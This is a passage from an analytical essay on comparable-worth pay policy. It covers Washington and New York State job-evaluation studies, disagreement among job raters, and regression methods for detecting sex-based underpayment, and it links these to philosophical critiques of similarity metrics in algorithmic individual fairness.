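Critics of comparable worth argued that wages match the number of workers to the number of jobs, which a point score cannot do. An employer that pays too little cannot fill its posts, and one that pays more than it needs to has to turn away people who would have worked for less. Willis's plan gave a nurse 147 more points than a computer systems analyst, so a state that followed it would have had to pay nurses more than analysts. It could have cut the analysts' pay and lost them to private firms, or raised the nurses' pay above the analysts' without knowing whether it was short of nurses. The Heritage Foundation added that evaluators who ignore supply and demand still rely on subjective judgement, because they substitute their own for the judgements of all the employers, workers and consumers who make up the market.

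Rector (1988), in *The Pseudo-Science of Comparable Worth*, offered two pieces of evidence that market wages were fair to women. If employers paid women less than their work brought in, industries with many women's jobs should make unusually high profits, but their profits were average. He also cited an experiment at a manufacturing firm, which offered men and women in the same blue-collar jobs a move to the production line, with better pay, longer hours and harder, less pleasant work. The women wanted $1,200 a year more than the men did to accept, and nearly half of them would not move for any amount. On his account, part of the premium on men's jobs pays for conditions that women are more reluctant to accept.

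This last argument reveals a weakness in the Willis plan. The plan allots only 20 points to working conditions, so nearly all of a premium for harsh work would appear as an unexplained gap.

### The reply

The reply is that market wages may already reflect discrimination. The National Academies committee made this point about plans that take their weights from existing wages and so reproduce any bias in them. It also applies to salary surveys. Some of the 2,700 employers in Washington's survey may have set low rates for women's jobs for the reasons GE and Westinghouse once did. Each could defend its rates by pointing to the others, and the state could defend its own by pointing to them all. The U.S. Supreme Court had refused to accept the market as an excuse in *Corning*, but the men and women in that case did equal work.

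Average profits do not rule this out, because if a whole industry underpays women, competition may turn the savings into lower prices for customers rather than higher profits. Women also could not quickly escape low pay by changing occupation. The National Academies committee, in a passage that Killingsworth quotes, observed that nurses and librarians had spent years training and might not want to become plumbers, so equal access to men's jobs would raise women's pay only slowly.

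In a 1985 exchange with Evans, by then a US senator, Phyllis Schlafly, who had led the campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment, said that "compensation commissars" would set wages. Evans asked in reply whether Fortune 500 companies were biased too, since they rated jobs in much the same way, and whether a perfect market would need union contracts or civil service pay scales.

The Willis study is good evidence that the state paid women's jobs less than their rated content implied, but much weaker evidence of why. A shortage of truck drivers and a custom of paying less for laundry work would both produce the same $460 gap at 97 points. Telling them apart would require data on vacancies and applicants for each job, which point plans do not record.

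### Who could enforce the points

Dwork and colleagues imagined that an outside body might supply the metric. In Washington, the state supplied it as the employer, and two governors cited its results, but the employees it showed to be underpaid could not enforce it.

A lender could end up in the same position if it commissioned a similarity metric, learned that its model treats nearly identical applicants very differently, and kept the model. By analogy with the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, it would be free to ignore the metric unless applicants could show that it kept the model in order to harm one group. Applicants would have a stronger case if the lender had adopted the metric for its decisions and then departed from it only for women, as the Oregon guards said their county had done. A careful lender would therefore have a reason to avoid formally adopting its metric.

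Holding lenders to any metric they commission would create the opposite problem, because the easiest way to avoid liability would be not to commission one. A legislature can avoid both problems by requiring the measurement and setting a date by which decisions must follow it. Washington did this in 1983, and the European Union has since done part of it by writing job criteria into law. Washington's statute did not say how close to equal the pay had to be, and it left the schedule to the state's personnel department.

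### The settlement

Most of the unions' gains came through politics. Booth Gardner had promised a settlement when he ran for governor in 1984. In June 1985, before the appeals court ruled, the legislature set aside $41.4 million on condition that the two sides agree by January 1, 1986 and the unions drop all their claims. The two sides signed on December 31. The workers received no back pay, and the unions gave up their appeal. Newman had wanted to take the case to the Supreme Court, so the state federation's director had AFSCME's president fire him. The Ninth Circuit then dismissed the request for a larger panel to rehear the case, and Kennedy's opinion stayed in force.

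The agreement did not require equal pay for equal points. Remick drew a regression line through the 1985 salaries and points of the state's benchmark jobs, the ones it used in its salary surveys. By mid-1993 every job had to pay at least 95% of what this line gave for its points:

p(x) ≥ 0.95 (a + b(w·x))

The values of a and b come from the regression. Its line was fitted to men's and women's jobs together, so it lay below a line for men's jobs alone. Suppose a men's job pays $1,250 a month, a women's job with the same points pays $1,000, and the fitted line passes midway between them at $1,125. Pay for the women's job then has to rise to $1,069, which closes just over a quarter of the $250 gap.

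The formula sets a minimum for pay, whereas the Lipschitz condition limits the pay difference between any two jobs. The state cut nobody's salary, so jobs far above the line stayed there. In 1991 truck drivers still earned $165 a month more than warehouse workers with the same 97 points.

The floor raised women's pay. GAO examined 109 benchmark jobs and found that 44 were paid below the target in 1985 and 19 in 1991. Among the lower-scoring jobs, pay in women's classes rose from about 80% to about 90% of pay in comparable men's classes. The pay gap in the highest-scoring jobs was much smaller to begin with and hardly changed. GAO estimated the total cost through 1993 at $571 million, or about 2.6% of what the state spent on salaries and benefits over those years.

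## Three consulting firms rate the same 27 jobs: is there a true similarity to find?

The Ninth Circuit refused to hold Washington State to the Willis study partly on the ground that another study of the same jobs could have come out differently. Sixteen years later, *An Experimental Study of Job Evaluation and Comparable Worth* (Arnault, Gordon and colleagues, 2001) tested that possibility directly. Three commercial job evaluation firms rated the same 27 jobs in one company. Statistical analysis of the ratings showed that the firms differed in which job trait, or combination of traits, they used to judge a job's worth.

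This is a more serious problem than careless rating. Careless ratings would scatter around the true values, so the average of many would come close. But the three firms measured different things, as if one had weighed a set of parcels and another had measured their length, and more ratings would not bring their results together.

Arnault and colleagues concluded that at least one of the firms must have failed to measure inherent job worth accurately, and that the results of any comparable worth scheme may depend heavily on which evaluator the employer hires. Three firms and one company are too few to show how often evaluators disagree. But these were professional job evaluators, the kind a state or court would have hired as experts.

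### Twenty jobs, four raters, three methods

An older experiment shows how such differences affect pay. *Job Evaluation as a Determinant of Job Worth*, Madigan's 1982 doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, compared ratings of 20 jobs in a public information and education service in Michigan, from clerk typist to the director of an urban office. The four raters were Madigan, two men from the personnel department and a woman from the service's training institute. They interviewed job holders and supervisors for about an hour and a half each and discussed every job at length. Each rater then rated every job by three methods.

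Five employees of the service wrote the first method, a custom point plan with a maximum of 1,000 points. They chose ten factors and agreed on the weights. The standard plan was a commercial product that many employers used for managers and technical staff, with three broad factors: knowledge, problem solving and accountability. The Position Analysis Questionnaire (PAQ) has 187 questions about what a worker does, and an equation predicts a salary from the answers. Its developers had fitted the equation to the pay of 340 jobs in 45 organisations, so its weights come from the market.

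Madigan compared the raters in pairs. He calculated the correlation between each pair's total scores, where 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly together, and then checked whether both raters would have put each job in the same one of twelve pay grades. Six pairs of raters and 20 jobs give 120 pay-grade comparisons for each method.

| Method | Correlation between two raters | Same grade | One grade apart | Two or more grades apart |
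|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom plan | 0.93 to 0.98 | 61 | 45 | 14 |
| PAQ | 0.93 to 0.98 | 56 | 46 | 18 |
| Standard plan | 0.72 to 0.93 | 45 | 44 | 31 |

A correlation of 0.95 sounds like near-perfect agreement, yet with the custom plan two raters chose different grades about half the time. The correlation is high because the jobs are so unlike. Everyone scores a director far above a typist, and that easy agreement hides smaller disputes in between. The usual estimate of the error in a single score is

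standard error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

Scores on the custom plan had a standard deviation of about 188 points, so a reliability of 0.95 gives a standard error of about 42. A 95% range therefore extends about 82 points on either side of a job's score, while most of the twelve grades were only 70 points wide.

Madigan next averaged the four raters' scores, which removes some of the individual error, and compared the methods with one another. The custom plan's scores correlated at 0.95 with those of each of the other two methods, and the standard plan's correlated at 0.85 with the PAQ's. Yet all three methods agreed on the grade of only three of the 20 jobs, or six when the grades were widened so that there were nine. The regional supervisor's job ranked sixth on the custom plan, seventh on the standard plan and first on the PAQ. Madigan also cites an earlier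 comparison by Robinson and colleagues, who rated 19 city jobs by five methods. The correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, but one job ranked first, second, fourth, sixth or ninth depending on the method.

Madigan admits that the grade counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because his grade boundaries were arbitrary and two scores a few points apart can fall on either side of one. But a one-grade difference still matters to the person in the job. In EIGE's example, each grade pays 15% more than the one below, not far short of the 20% gap Willis measured between men's and women's jobs in Washington.

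That comparison does not discredit Willis's finding. Random rating errors push some jobs up and others down, so they largely cancel out over 121 job classes, and a gap that persists in the average needs another explanation. These errors are a much bigger problem for a claim that one particular woman's job equals one particular man's. The National Academies committee said that where an employer does not pay strictly by its plan, evidence of discrimination has to come from a pattern of underpaid jobs rather than from single cases. But averaging over more jobs does not remove a systematic error, such as an evaluator's preference for the traits that men's jobs tend to have.

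### What the raters agreed on

The close agreement on total scores is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. Raters agreed less about the separate factors than about the totals. Under the custom plan, the average correlation between raters was about 0.75 for the experience a job needs, and one pair's correlation for skill in dealing with people was 0.58. If each factor had its own random error, some of that error would cancel out in the total. Madigan suspected another cause, that raters who thought a job's total didn't make sense went back and changed the factor scores until it did. Talks with the other three raters afterwards partly confirmed this. To that extent, the agreement reflects an idea, shared by colleagues in one organisation, of how the jobs ranked.

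The ten factors also measured far fewer than ten distinct things. Education scores alone accounted for 59% to 73% of the variation in each rater's totals, and education and fiscal responsibility together accounted for at least 86%. Madigan suggested that job worth may be close to a single quality, or that raters may be unable to distinguish the factors, but he could not determine which from his data.

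### Does each job have one true worth?

Arnault and colleagues needed three premises to conclude that at least one firm had failed: each job has an inherent worth, independent of supply and demand; all three firms were trying to measure it; and they measured different things. If all three premises are true, at least one firm must have failed, because different quantities cannot all be the job's inherent worth.

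Their experiment supports the last premise. The second is plausible for firms that sell their ratings as measures of worth, though a firm may only be offering its view of what an employer should reward. They took the first premise from comparable worth itself, which they say rests on it. The National Academies committee had denied that premise twenty years earlier, saying that no absolute standard of job worth existed. The committee used "worth" to mean whatever features a given plan identifies and measures. It considered productivity as a less subjective standard but abandoned it as too hard to apply. To rate the jobs in a hospital, for example, someone would have to work out how much nurses, doctors, orderlies and secretaries each contribute to its output, and nobody agreed on how to measure that output.

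In the committee's view, a firm that gives most weight to responsibility and a firm that gives most weight to skill are recommending different pay policies, not measuring the same quantity with different accuracy. Madigan later saw the same difficulty in his own study, writing that testing whether methods converge "presumes the existence of a single or true construct". He had expected the methods to embody different ideas of worth, so he concluded that convergence was the wrong test.

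The second conclusion, that results depend on the evaluator, does not need the disputed premise that jobs have a true worth, and it is more troubling if that premise is false. A better study could in principle expose a bad evaluator if there were a true worth to measure. Without one, an employer can pick whichever respectable plan comes closest to the pay it already wants to give. Madigan expected employers to do this, and thought that discrimination claims would then depend on whether the employer had followed its own plan.

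McCormick, an industrial psychologist on the committee, thought its position incoherent. In *Minority Report*, he argued that nobody can make an objective claim of bias unless there is some underlying hierarchy of job values. In his view the labor market provides that hierarchy, imperfectly, through the rates it sets for skill, effort, responsibility and unpleasant conditions. He had helped to develop the PAQ, which applies this idea, and he pointed out that it could also uncover underpayment. A colleague who used it to grade jobs at two utility companies and a savings and loan association found that men earned appreciably more than women in jobs of the same grade, and the companies then adjusted the women's salaries.

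McCormick's objection works against the claim that women earn less than their jobs are truly worth, but not against the narrower complaint that an employer values a feature more when men's jobs have it. GE's manual rated women's jobs and then took a third off their pay, and we can see the bias in that without a universal hierarchy of jobs. Market rates also can't settle the dispute neutrally if they already contain the discrimination at issue. New York State later ran into this problem when it derived its weights from existing pay.

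The two views of worth lead to different ways of handling a disagreement. Suppose each set of weights in the earlier table belongs to a different consulting firm. For the two invented jobs, one firm puts job A 40 points ahead, one scores the jobs equally, and one puts job B 100 points ahead. Their average puts B ahead by 20. If the firms are all measuring one true worth imprecisely, 20 is a sensible estimate. If they hold different views about how much heat and noise should count, averaging lets the firm with the strongest view decide the result, while a vote would produce a tie. Neither procedure would reveal anything about the jobs, so the employer and its workers would also have to defend their choice of procedure.

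### Ground truth in individual fairness

Dwork and colleagues allowed for both possibilities when they said that a similarity metric should express the truth or, failing that, society's best approximation of it. The truth here corresponds to inherent job worth. Society's best approximation resembles the committee's position, except that society has to agree on the measure, whereas the committee thought an employer could set its own.

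For some decisions, later outcomes give partial evidence of who was similar. A lender eventually learns who repaid, but two people who both repaid may have been very different risks when they applied. Even a perfect forecast would not settle which differences a lender or a university may act on. Coming from a rich family may well help a student graduate, but a university can accept this and still consider it wrong to prefer rich applicants.

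Dwork and colleagues recognised that people might want to adjust a metric for such reasons. They mention college admissions offices that add points to disadvantaged students' test scores. But the mathematics works with any metric, so the calculation can't show that a metric is bad. Two careful teams could build different metrics for the same university and each produce a classifier that passes the test under its own metric.

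Better data will help if the teams differ because their data are poor. If they differ over whether volunteering should count, someone has to decide. The public, revisable metric that Dwork and colleagues wanted suits this second case well, since people can then argue about volunteering directly. Another option is the committee's narrower approach, in which a lender could declare which features it counts and an auditor could hold it to them for all its applicants. Two lenders could still treat the same applicant differently, just as the committee's approach leaves two employers free to pay nurses differently.

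### Alike in which respects?

Legal scholars and philosophers had asked whether "treat like cases alike" has any content. Peter Westen, an American law professor, argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that it does not. To know that two people are alike in the way that matters, one must already have a rule about how to treat people with certain characteristics. Applying that rule correctly to both people will treat them alike, so the demand for equality adds nothing. If the law lets every citizen over 18 vote, a 30-year-old citizen whom officials turn away can complain that they broke this law without mentioning any other voter.

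Equal pay is a hard case for Westen. No law set the pay of Corning's inspectors at 53 cents an hour. The women were entitled to that rate only because the men received it. Westen could answer that the Equal Pay Act is itself the rule, and that it specifies the respects in which jobs must match. Those respects do seem to come from the Act, but the comparison is not superfluous, because without the men's wage the Act would not have determined what Corning had to pay.

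The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a more general attack on similarity in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), using the example of luggage at an airport. An onlooker may notice shape, size and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and a passenger about destination and ownership. Which bags are most alike depends on who compares them and why. Once someone has said that two bags both weigh 20 kilos, calling them similar adds no information.

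Individual fairness has a partial answer, because it defines similarity separately for each task. The pilot's task makes weight the relevant feature, and a well-defined medical question might similarly determine which signs in an X-ray are relevant. But the task of setting fair pay does not determine which features of a job are relevant, because people who agree on the task still disagree about whether schooling should count for more than training on the job.

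Satosi Watanabe, who worked on information theory, proved a theorem that supports Goodman's point, usually known as the ugly duckling theorem. If every property counts equally, any two things have exactly as many properties in common as any other two, so a duckling resembles a swan as much as one swan resembles another. Here a property is any way of dividing the objects into those that have it and those that lack it. Three objects allow eight such divisions:

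| Property | Truck driver | Laundry worker | Secretary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives all day | yes | no | no |
| Works with steam | no | yes | no |
| Takes shorthand | no | no | yes |
| Lifts heavy loads | yes | yes | no |
| Works indoors | no | yes | yes |
| Keeps written records | yes | no | yes |
| Works for the state | yes | yes | yes |
| Works under water | no | no | no |

The driver and the laundry worker share two properties, lifting heavy loads and working for the state. The laundry worker and the secretary also share two, working indoors and working for the state. The driver and the secretary share two as well. Adding more properties does not change these counts. "Does not take shorthand", for instance, picks out the same two jobs as "lifts heavy loads", so it is already in the table. Counted this way, any two of n objects share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so any two of the 27 jobs that the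 consulting firms rated would share 33,554,432.

Weights break the tie. If lifting counts three times and everything else once, the pair of driver and laundry worker scores 4 and the other pairs score 2. If working indoors counts three times instead, the laundry worker and the secretary become the closest pair.

Most of those 33 million properties are absurd, and many are arbitrary lists of jobs that no evaluator would consider, but leaving a property out still means giving it a weight of zero. The theorem implies only that someone must choose the weights, not that every choice is equally good. There are excellent reasons to count lifting heavy loads, which injures people's backs, and none to count an arbitrary list. But nobody can find the weights by studying the jobs more closely without first deciding what matters. A finding that the three firms used different traits is what one would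 expect if each had decided this for itself.

### Fleisher's four objections

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), the philosopher Will Fleisher raised similar doubts about the computer scientists' proposal, making four objections. He thinks the method is useful for finding unfairness, but denies that it defines fairness or should replace comparisons between groups.

#### Similar treatment can be unfair to everybody

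Fleisher describes a system that recommends rejecting every applicant to a college. It treats similar people similarly because it treats everyone identically, yet a capable student can reasonably call it unfair. In Fleisher's other example, the operators of a system that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending add the same large amount to every score for no reason. The differences between defendants stay the same, but everyone now looks more dangerous.

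A defender can reply that these systems are bad for some reason other than unfairness, perhaps because they are unjust or merely stupid. Fleisher doubts that fairness and justice can be separated so neatly, and he thinks "unfair" is exactly the right word for the rejected student to use. A better reply is that the condition does not define fairness but is one requirement among several. Something else then has to rule out rejecting everyone. The decision maker's loss function will do so only if it penalizes refusals heavily, and the cautious lender's in the earlier example did not. A separate rule, like the Equal Pay Act's ban on cutting wages, would not depend on the loss function.

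#### People's judgements of similarity may be biased

Some researchers hope to learn the metric by asking people, whom they call arbiters, which cases are alike. Pooling many answers reduces random error but does not correct a prejudice that most of the arbiters share, perhaps without knowing it.

Suppose every rater scores a women's job 20 points too low and also makes a random error of about 40 points. Averaging 100 raters shrinks the random error to about 4 points, but the average score remains about 20 points too low. The raters' agreement would not reveal the bias, because raters who all mark down the same jobs still agree with one another. Madigan saw no sign that his raters undervalued the home economists, whose jobs women had traditionally held, but his high correlations alone could not have ruled it out.

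Fleisher concedes much of the reply. Moral philosophers also have to start from people's judgements about particular cases, which they test against principles and one another. He recommends a similar check here, pairing a learned metric with statistics on how whole groups fare. This would often reveal that something is wrong but not always what, since a difference between groups can come from the arbiters, the features they compared or discrimination years earlier. Washington's two pay lines had not shown the cause either.

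#### The metric depends on moral judgements already made

Fleisher compares two universities. One trains its admissions system on past decisions that favoured white applicants, and the system learns to prefer them. Its predictions of success are accurate, because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to coaching, so it might treat a white applicant who scored 1400 as similar to a Black applicant who scored 1250.

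For each university, someone could construct a metric under which it satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Calling the first metric unfair and the second fair, or at least less unfair, requires a view about when race may count. The condition takes that view as an input, so it can't define fairness. Fleisher connects this with an older complaint in ethics and law that consistency principles are empty, which is close to Westen's argument.

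The best reply accepts the point and gives the metric a smaller role. People make the moral judgements, the metric records them, and the condition checks whether a system respects them in thousands of cases that nobody has time to examine. Fleisher's own example shows how this could work. Two applicants have nearly the same grades and test scores and come from the same school, but one family is richer. A university that has decided to ignore wealth puts them at a distance of 0.01. If its system gives the richer applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the poorer one 0.7, the gap of 0.2 exceeds that distance and violates the condition.

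Fleisher considers this reply promising, though it does not restore individual fairness as a definition of fairness. The history of job evaluation supports the reply. Westinghouse's ratings contained many debatable judgements, but they still gave the women at Trenton a standard to hold the company to. Their complaint about the 1965 regrading suggests, though, that this check works only if the institution cannot revise its metric after seeing the results.

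#### Some values have no common measure

The last objection is that a metric expresses every difference as a number, which may not be possible for some values. Suppose an admissions committee is choosing between Bridget and Claire, who both have a grade average of 3.8 and a test score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, Claire has won science competitions, and the committee can't decide between them. Then Claire retakes the test and gets 1320. If the two had been exactly equal before, the extra 20 points should break the tie, yet the committee may reasonably remain undecided. Philosophers take such cases as evidence that the values involved, here community and intellectual achievement, are incommensurable, meaning that no single scale measures both.

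Fleisher turns this into a contradiction. Let Alice be the ideal applicant, and let d measure each candidate's distance from her. The committee can't choose between Bridget and Claire, so they must be equally far from Alice:

d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire)

It can't choose between Bridget and the improved Claire either:

d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, improved Claire)

But the improved Claire is plainly better than the old one:

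d(Alice, improved Claire) < d(Alice, Claire)

The first two lines make the two versions of Claire equally distant from Alice, and the third makes their distances unequal, so no set of real numbers satisfies all three. Fleisher suggests a partial ranking of people as one alternative, but admits that it would constrain decisions less than a metric because it would not show how large the differences are.

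The contradiction depends on ranking the candidates by their distance from an ideal and on reading the committee's indecision as a tie. Individual fairness requires neither. It uses only the distance between each pair of people, to limit how differently the system may treat them. If Bridget is 0.05 from both versions of Claire, and the two versions are 0.01 from each other, the distances are consistent. They require the system to give all three nearly the same chance of admission, which seems fair when the committee finds the choice too close to decide.

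An employer must set a definite wage for each job, so it has to put unlike jobs on one scale. The National Academies committee thought this was difficult but possible in principle. Broad pay grades reduce the problem a little, because a small improvement in one feature usually leaves a job in the same grade.

The admissions committee's difficulty also remains. If the distance between Bridget and Claire is 0.05, they must receive almost equal chances of admission. If it is 0.5, the university could give one of them a 0.9 chance and the other 0.4. Choosing between those distances requires judging how different charity work is from winning science competitions, a comparison the committee could not make.

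## New York State: learning the weights from existing pay

An employer can avoid arguing over weights by deriving them from the wages it already pays, a method called policy-capturing. Someone scores each job on a set of factors, and a statistical calculation finds the weights that come closest to reproducing those wages. The employer's past pay decisions therefore determine how much heat and noise count relative to schooling.

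In the 1980s, New York State used the method to study jobs held by about 100,000 of its employees. Steinberg, Haignere and colleagues, who did the study, report in *The New York State Pay Equity Study* (1986) that officials and union leaders had considered ready-made point plans and rejected them. They wanted to base any raises on what the state already valued, not on a consultant's view of what it should value. But if the state had underpaid women in the past, weights learned from its pay could reproduce that underpayment. The wages in Washington's salary surveys might have had the same problem.

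### Three ways to fit the weights

The calculation is a regression. Let Y be a job's pay, and let J₁, J₂ and so on be its scores on the factors. The National Academies committee wrote the conventional version as

Y = a + b₁J₁ + b₂J₂ + …

A computer chooses the base rate a and the weights b₁, b₂ and so on to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual pay. If J₁ counts the months of training a job requires, b₁ is the extra predicted pay for one more month when the other scores stay the same. A job that needs 12 months of training is then predicted to pay 10b₁ more than a job that needs 2.

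Anyone who uses these weights to judge pay assumes that the employer paid only for job content. If the employer also paid men more for being men, factors common in men's jobs will get too much weight and factors common in women's jobs too little. The weights also depend on which jobs go into the calculation. The committee gave the example of a firm that uses only its best-paid factory jobs and its worst-paid office jobs, and so gets unusually low weights for the features of office work. But the method keeps most of the customary differences in pay, so it causes less upheaval than a new scale would.

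One correction adds F, the percentage of a job's holders who are women:

Y = a′ + b₁′J₁ + b₂′J₂ + … + cF

The weight c is the difference in pay associated with one more percentage point of women, between jobs with identical scores on every factor. A negative c means that the employer pays less for the same job content when more women do the work. The committee treated this as a measure of potential discrimination, assuming that the equation includes every legitimate reason for paying men's jobs more. If men's jobs required more mathematics and nobody had measured it, c would include the extra pay for mathematics and overstate the discrimination. The committee thought that the plan's designer should have to name and measure such a factor, not merely suggest that one might exist.

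The employer can then adjust pay in two ways. It can put the firm's average percentage of women into the equation for every job and pay what the equation predicts, which moves all jobs onto one line. Or it can start from each job's present pay and add back only the amount the c term subtracts for its percentage of women, which keeps any other peculiarity in the job's pay, such as a premium for a scarce skill.

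The other correction uses the original equation but fits it only to jobs that white men mostly hold, and the employer then applies those weights to every job. This assumes that white men in such jobs face no discrimination, so their pay shows what the market rewards, and nobody has to settle what pay ought to reward. The method is weak when women's jobs differ in kind, because a feature that is rare in white men's jobs cannot get a reliable weight from them. The committee described both corrections as untried and would not recommend either without reservation.

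### When only women do the keyboard work

A small invented example shows what each equation can and cannot detect. Suppose an employer pays every job 100, plus 10 for each level of education the job requires, less 20 if women hold it. Keyboard work has no effect on pay. Nobody has written this rule down, and an analyst sees only the jobs:

| Held by | Education level | Keyboard level | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
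| Men | 2 | 0 | 120 |
| Men | 6 | 0 | 160 |
| Women | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| Women | 6 | 4 | 140 |

If the analyst regresses pay on education and keyboard work, leaving sex out, the result is

pay = 100 + 10 × education − 5 × keyboard

This equation reproduces all four wages exactly. The women's jobs have a keyboard level of 4, so the weight of −5 lowers their predicted wages by 20, which is the whole discount. Because the fit is perfect, the analyst has no reason to suspect that the low weight on keyboard work comes from the discount.

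Adding sex to the equation does not help here. Let k be the weight on keyboard work and c the weight on being a women's job. The four wages require only that

4k + c = −20

The figures fit perfectly if keyboard work is weighted at −5 a level with no discount for women, at 0 with a discount of 20, or at +5 with a discount of 40. The two effects cannot be separated using these figures, because all the keyboard jobs are women's jobs and vice versa. A larger sample with the same pattern would not help.

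The analyst can recover the employer's rule if the data also include one keyboard job that men hold, with education at 2, keyboard work at 4 and pay of 120. That job pays the same as the men's job with equal education and no keyboard work, so k must be 0. It pays 20 more than the women's job with identical scores, so c must be −20.

The extra job resolves the problem only if the analyst also includes sex in the regression. If sex is left out, the two jobs at (2, 4) have identical scores but different pay, so the regression cannot fit both. The estimated weight on keyboard work is then about −3.6 a level, and the weight on education falls from 10 to about 8.6, even though education had nothing to do with the discount.

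The result also depends entirely on that one job. If it paid 110 for some unrelated reason, the equation would give keyboard work a weight of −2.5 per level and estimate the discount for women's jobs at 10, half its true size.

Fitting the equation to the two original men's jobs gives pay = 100 + 10 × education, with no weight for keyboard work because neither job involves it. The equation then predicts pay of 120 and 160 for the women's jobs. Those figures are right, but only because keyboard work adds nothing under this employer's rule. If keyboard work deserved a premium, an equation fitted to these men's jobs could not detect it.

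Once the analyst knows the discount is 20, the two ways of correcting pay give different results. Treating all four original jobs as half female sets pay at 110 for both jobs at education level 2 and 150 for both at level 6. This raises pay by 10 in the women's jobs and lowers it by 10 in the men's, so the payroll stays at 520. Adding the full 20 back to the women's jobs raises the payroll by 40 and cuts nobody's pay.

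### Asking employees what their jobs involve

In a 1982 contract, New York State and the Civil Service Employees Association, the workers' union, agreed to pay for the state's study. A year later they gave the work to the Center for Women in Government at the state university in Albany. One member of the team, the sociologist Donald Treiman, had worked on the National Academies report.

New York had more than 7,350 job titles, too many for a committee to discuss one by one as Washington's committee had. Between late 1984 and early 1985, the researchers instead mailed out 36,812 questionnaires asking employees to describe their own jobs. Every question offered a fixed set of answers, and the text required only a seventh-grade reading level, so that the scores would not depend on how well people wrote. After checking the 27,394 replies, the team had 25,852 usable questionnaires covering 2,582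 job titles.

Steinberg and colleagues averaged the answers within each job title. This reduced the effect of individuals who exaggerated or played down their work, but not the effect of habits that most people in a job shared. As a check, the researchers had also asked supervisors some of the questions in a pilot survey, and the two sets of answers substantially agreed.

Next they used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, to reduce 80 questions and three combined measures to a manageable number of factors. The factor for contact with difficult clients combined four questions, about the seriousness of clients' problems, emotionally troubled clients, sick or injured people, and the number of patients or inmates served. Questions about advising and interviewing clients had seemed to belong there too, but the team left them out because their answers also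 rose and fell with those on dealing with the public.

The 14 factors were management and supervision, unfavourable working conditions, contact with difficult clients, communication with the public, education, data entry, group facilitation, computer programming, fiscal responsibility, stress, autonomy, consequences of error, unpaid overtime, and mental demands. Policy-capturing calculates the weights, but the list of factors also depended on the researchers' judgment. They tried five groupings and kept the one with 14 factors because it was the easiest to interpret. They then discarded its last factor, which none of the questions matched well, and built "mental demands" themselves.

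### What New York paid for

The team regressed each job's salary grade on these factors and some separate questions, such as how much experience the job required. They used only the 1,601 titles with at least four holders, because one resignation in a two-person job can change the share of women from half to all.

The researchers calculated three pay lines. The first used all 1,601 job titles, regardless of who held them. The adjusted line also included the proportions of women and of Black and Hispanic employees in each title. The white men's line used only the 464 titles in which at least 90% of the holders were men and at least 90% were neither Black nor Hispanic. Each line accounted for 88% or 89% of the variation in salary grades. Education and experience together accounted for nearly 81%.

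Every factor ran from 0, for the job with the least of it, to 1, for the job with the most. A factor's weight is therefore the number of grades between two jobs that differ only in that factor, one at 0 and the other at 1. One grade was worth about 5% in salary.

| Feature of the job | All jobs | Adjusted line | White men's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education required | 11.8 | 11.9 | 9.7 |
| Experience required | 8.5 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
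| Complexity of writing | 5.9 | 5.6 | 11.5 |
| Mental demands | 8.7 | 7.6 | not in the equation |
| Doing the same task over and over | −3.6 | −3.1 | not in the equation |
| Communication with the public | −1.5 | −1.5 | −3.4 |
| Unfavourable working conditions | −2.1 | −3.1 | −4.4 |
| Only women hold the job | not in the equation | −2.0 | not in the equation |

Stress, data entry, contact with difficult clients and computer programming had no detectable effect on a job's grade once the equation included the job's other features. Fiscal responsibility and autonomy had none either, probably because the management factor already covered most of what they measured. The result for programming is surprising, since employers often said they had to pay more for computer skills because those skills were scarce.

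Dealing with the public and working in heat, noise or fumes lowered a job's grade compared with jobs that were otherwise alike. Critics of comparable worth had described the opposite, a premium for harsh work.

These negative weights do not all have the same explanation. Adding sex to the equation increases the penalty for bad conditions by about half, from −2.1 to −3.1. This fits the mechanism in the keyboard example, but in the opposite direction. Men did most of the dirty and strenuous work, so when the equation omits sex, the extra pay for men's jobs hides part of the penalty. The weight on public contact hardly changes when sex is added, and it is more than twice as negative among white men's jobs. The state seems to have paid less for public contact whoever did it.

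Steinberg and colleagues pointed out that an employer can apply one set of weights to everybody and still be biased against women if the features it ignores occur mostly in women's jobs. Their examples included data entry and the care of difficult clients, which women and minorities often provided. Regression can show that the state paid nothing for such work, but not whether it should have. The researchers told the state that it could give these factors any weight it chose.

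The white men's line gave little information about clerical work, for the reason the invented example suggests. The state's administrative bargaining unit contained 165 of the titles in the full sample but only four of the white men's titles, so an analyst looking for men who did the same work as the state's typists and data entry operators would have found very few.

### One job, three salary grades

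To explain the adjusted line, Steinberg and colleagues invented figures for a typist and a truck driver. Both jobs score 0.4 on skill, but the driver's job scores 0.4 on responsibility and the typist's 0.3. The base is 3.3 grades, skill is worth 13, responsibility is worth 18, and a job that only women hold loses 2:

Typist: 3.3 + 13(0.4) + 18(0.3) − 2 = 11.9

Truck driver: 3.3 + 13(0.4) + 18(0.4) = 15.7

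The driver's greater responsibility accounts for 1.8 grades of the 3.8-grade gap, and the sex of the job holders accounts for the other 2. Without the penalty, the typist's job would be at grade 13.9.

The real penalty, by coincidence, was also about 2 grades. Before the adjustment for job content, jobs that only women held were 8.1 grades below jobs that only men held, so content accounted for about three-quarters of the difference. That share depends on how the state valued content. If New York undervalued the kinds of work that women mostly did, some of the 6 grades explained by content are underpayment too. The same caution applies to race. Jobs that only Black and Hispanic employees held were 8.5 grades below jobs that none of them held, and after the adjustment the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

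The jobs that the study assessed for underpayment were on average 1.6 grades too low on the adjusted line, or about 8% of salary, and 2.9 grades too low on the white men's line, or about 15%. Over 55,000 employees were in jobs more than half a grade too low on the adjusted line, and over 65,000 on the white men's line. Jobs near the bottom of the scale were furthest behind, and clerical and health care jobs in grade 6 or below were often four or five grades too low.

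For a single job, the choice of line could matter even more:

| Job | Actual grade | All jobs | Adjusted line | White men's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry machine operator | 4 | 7.6 | 8.7 | 11.7 |
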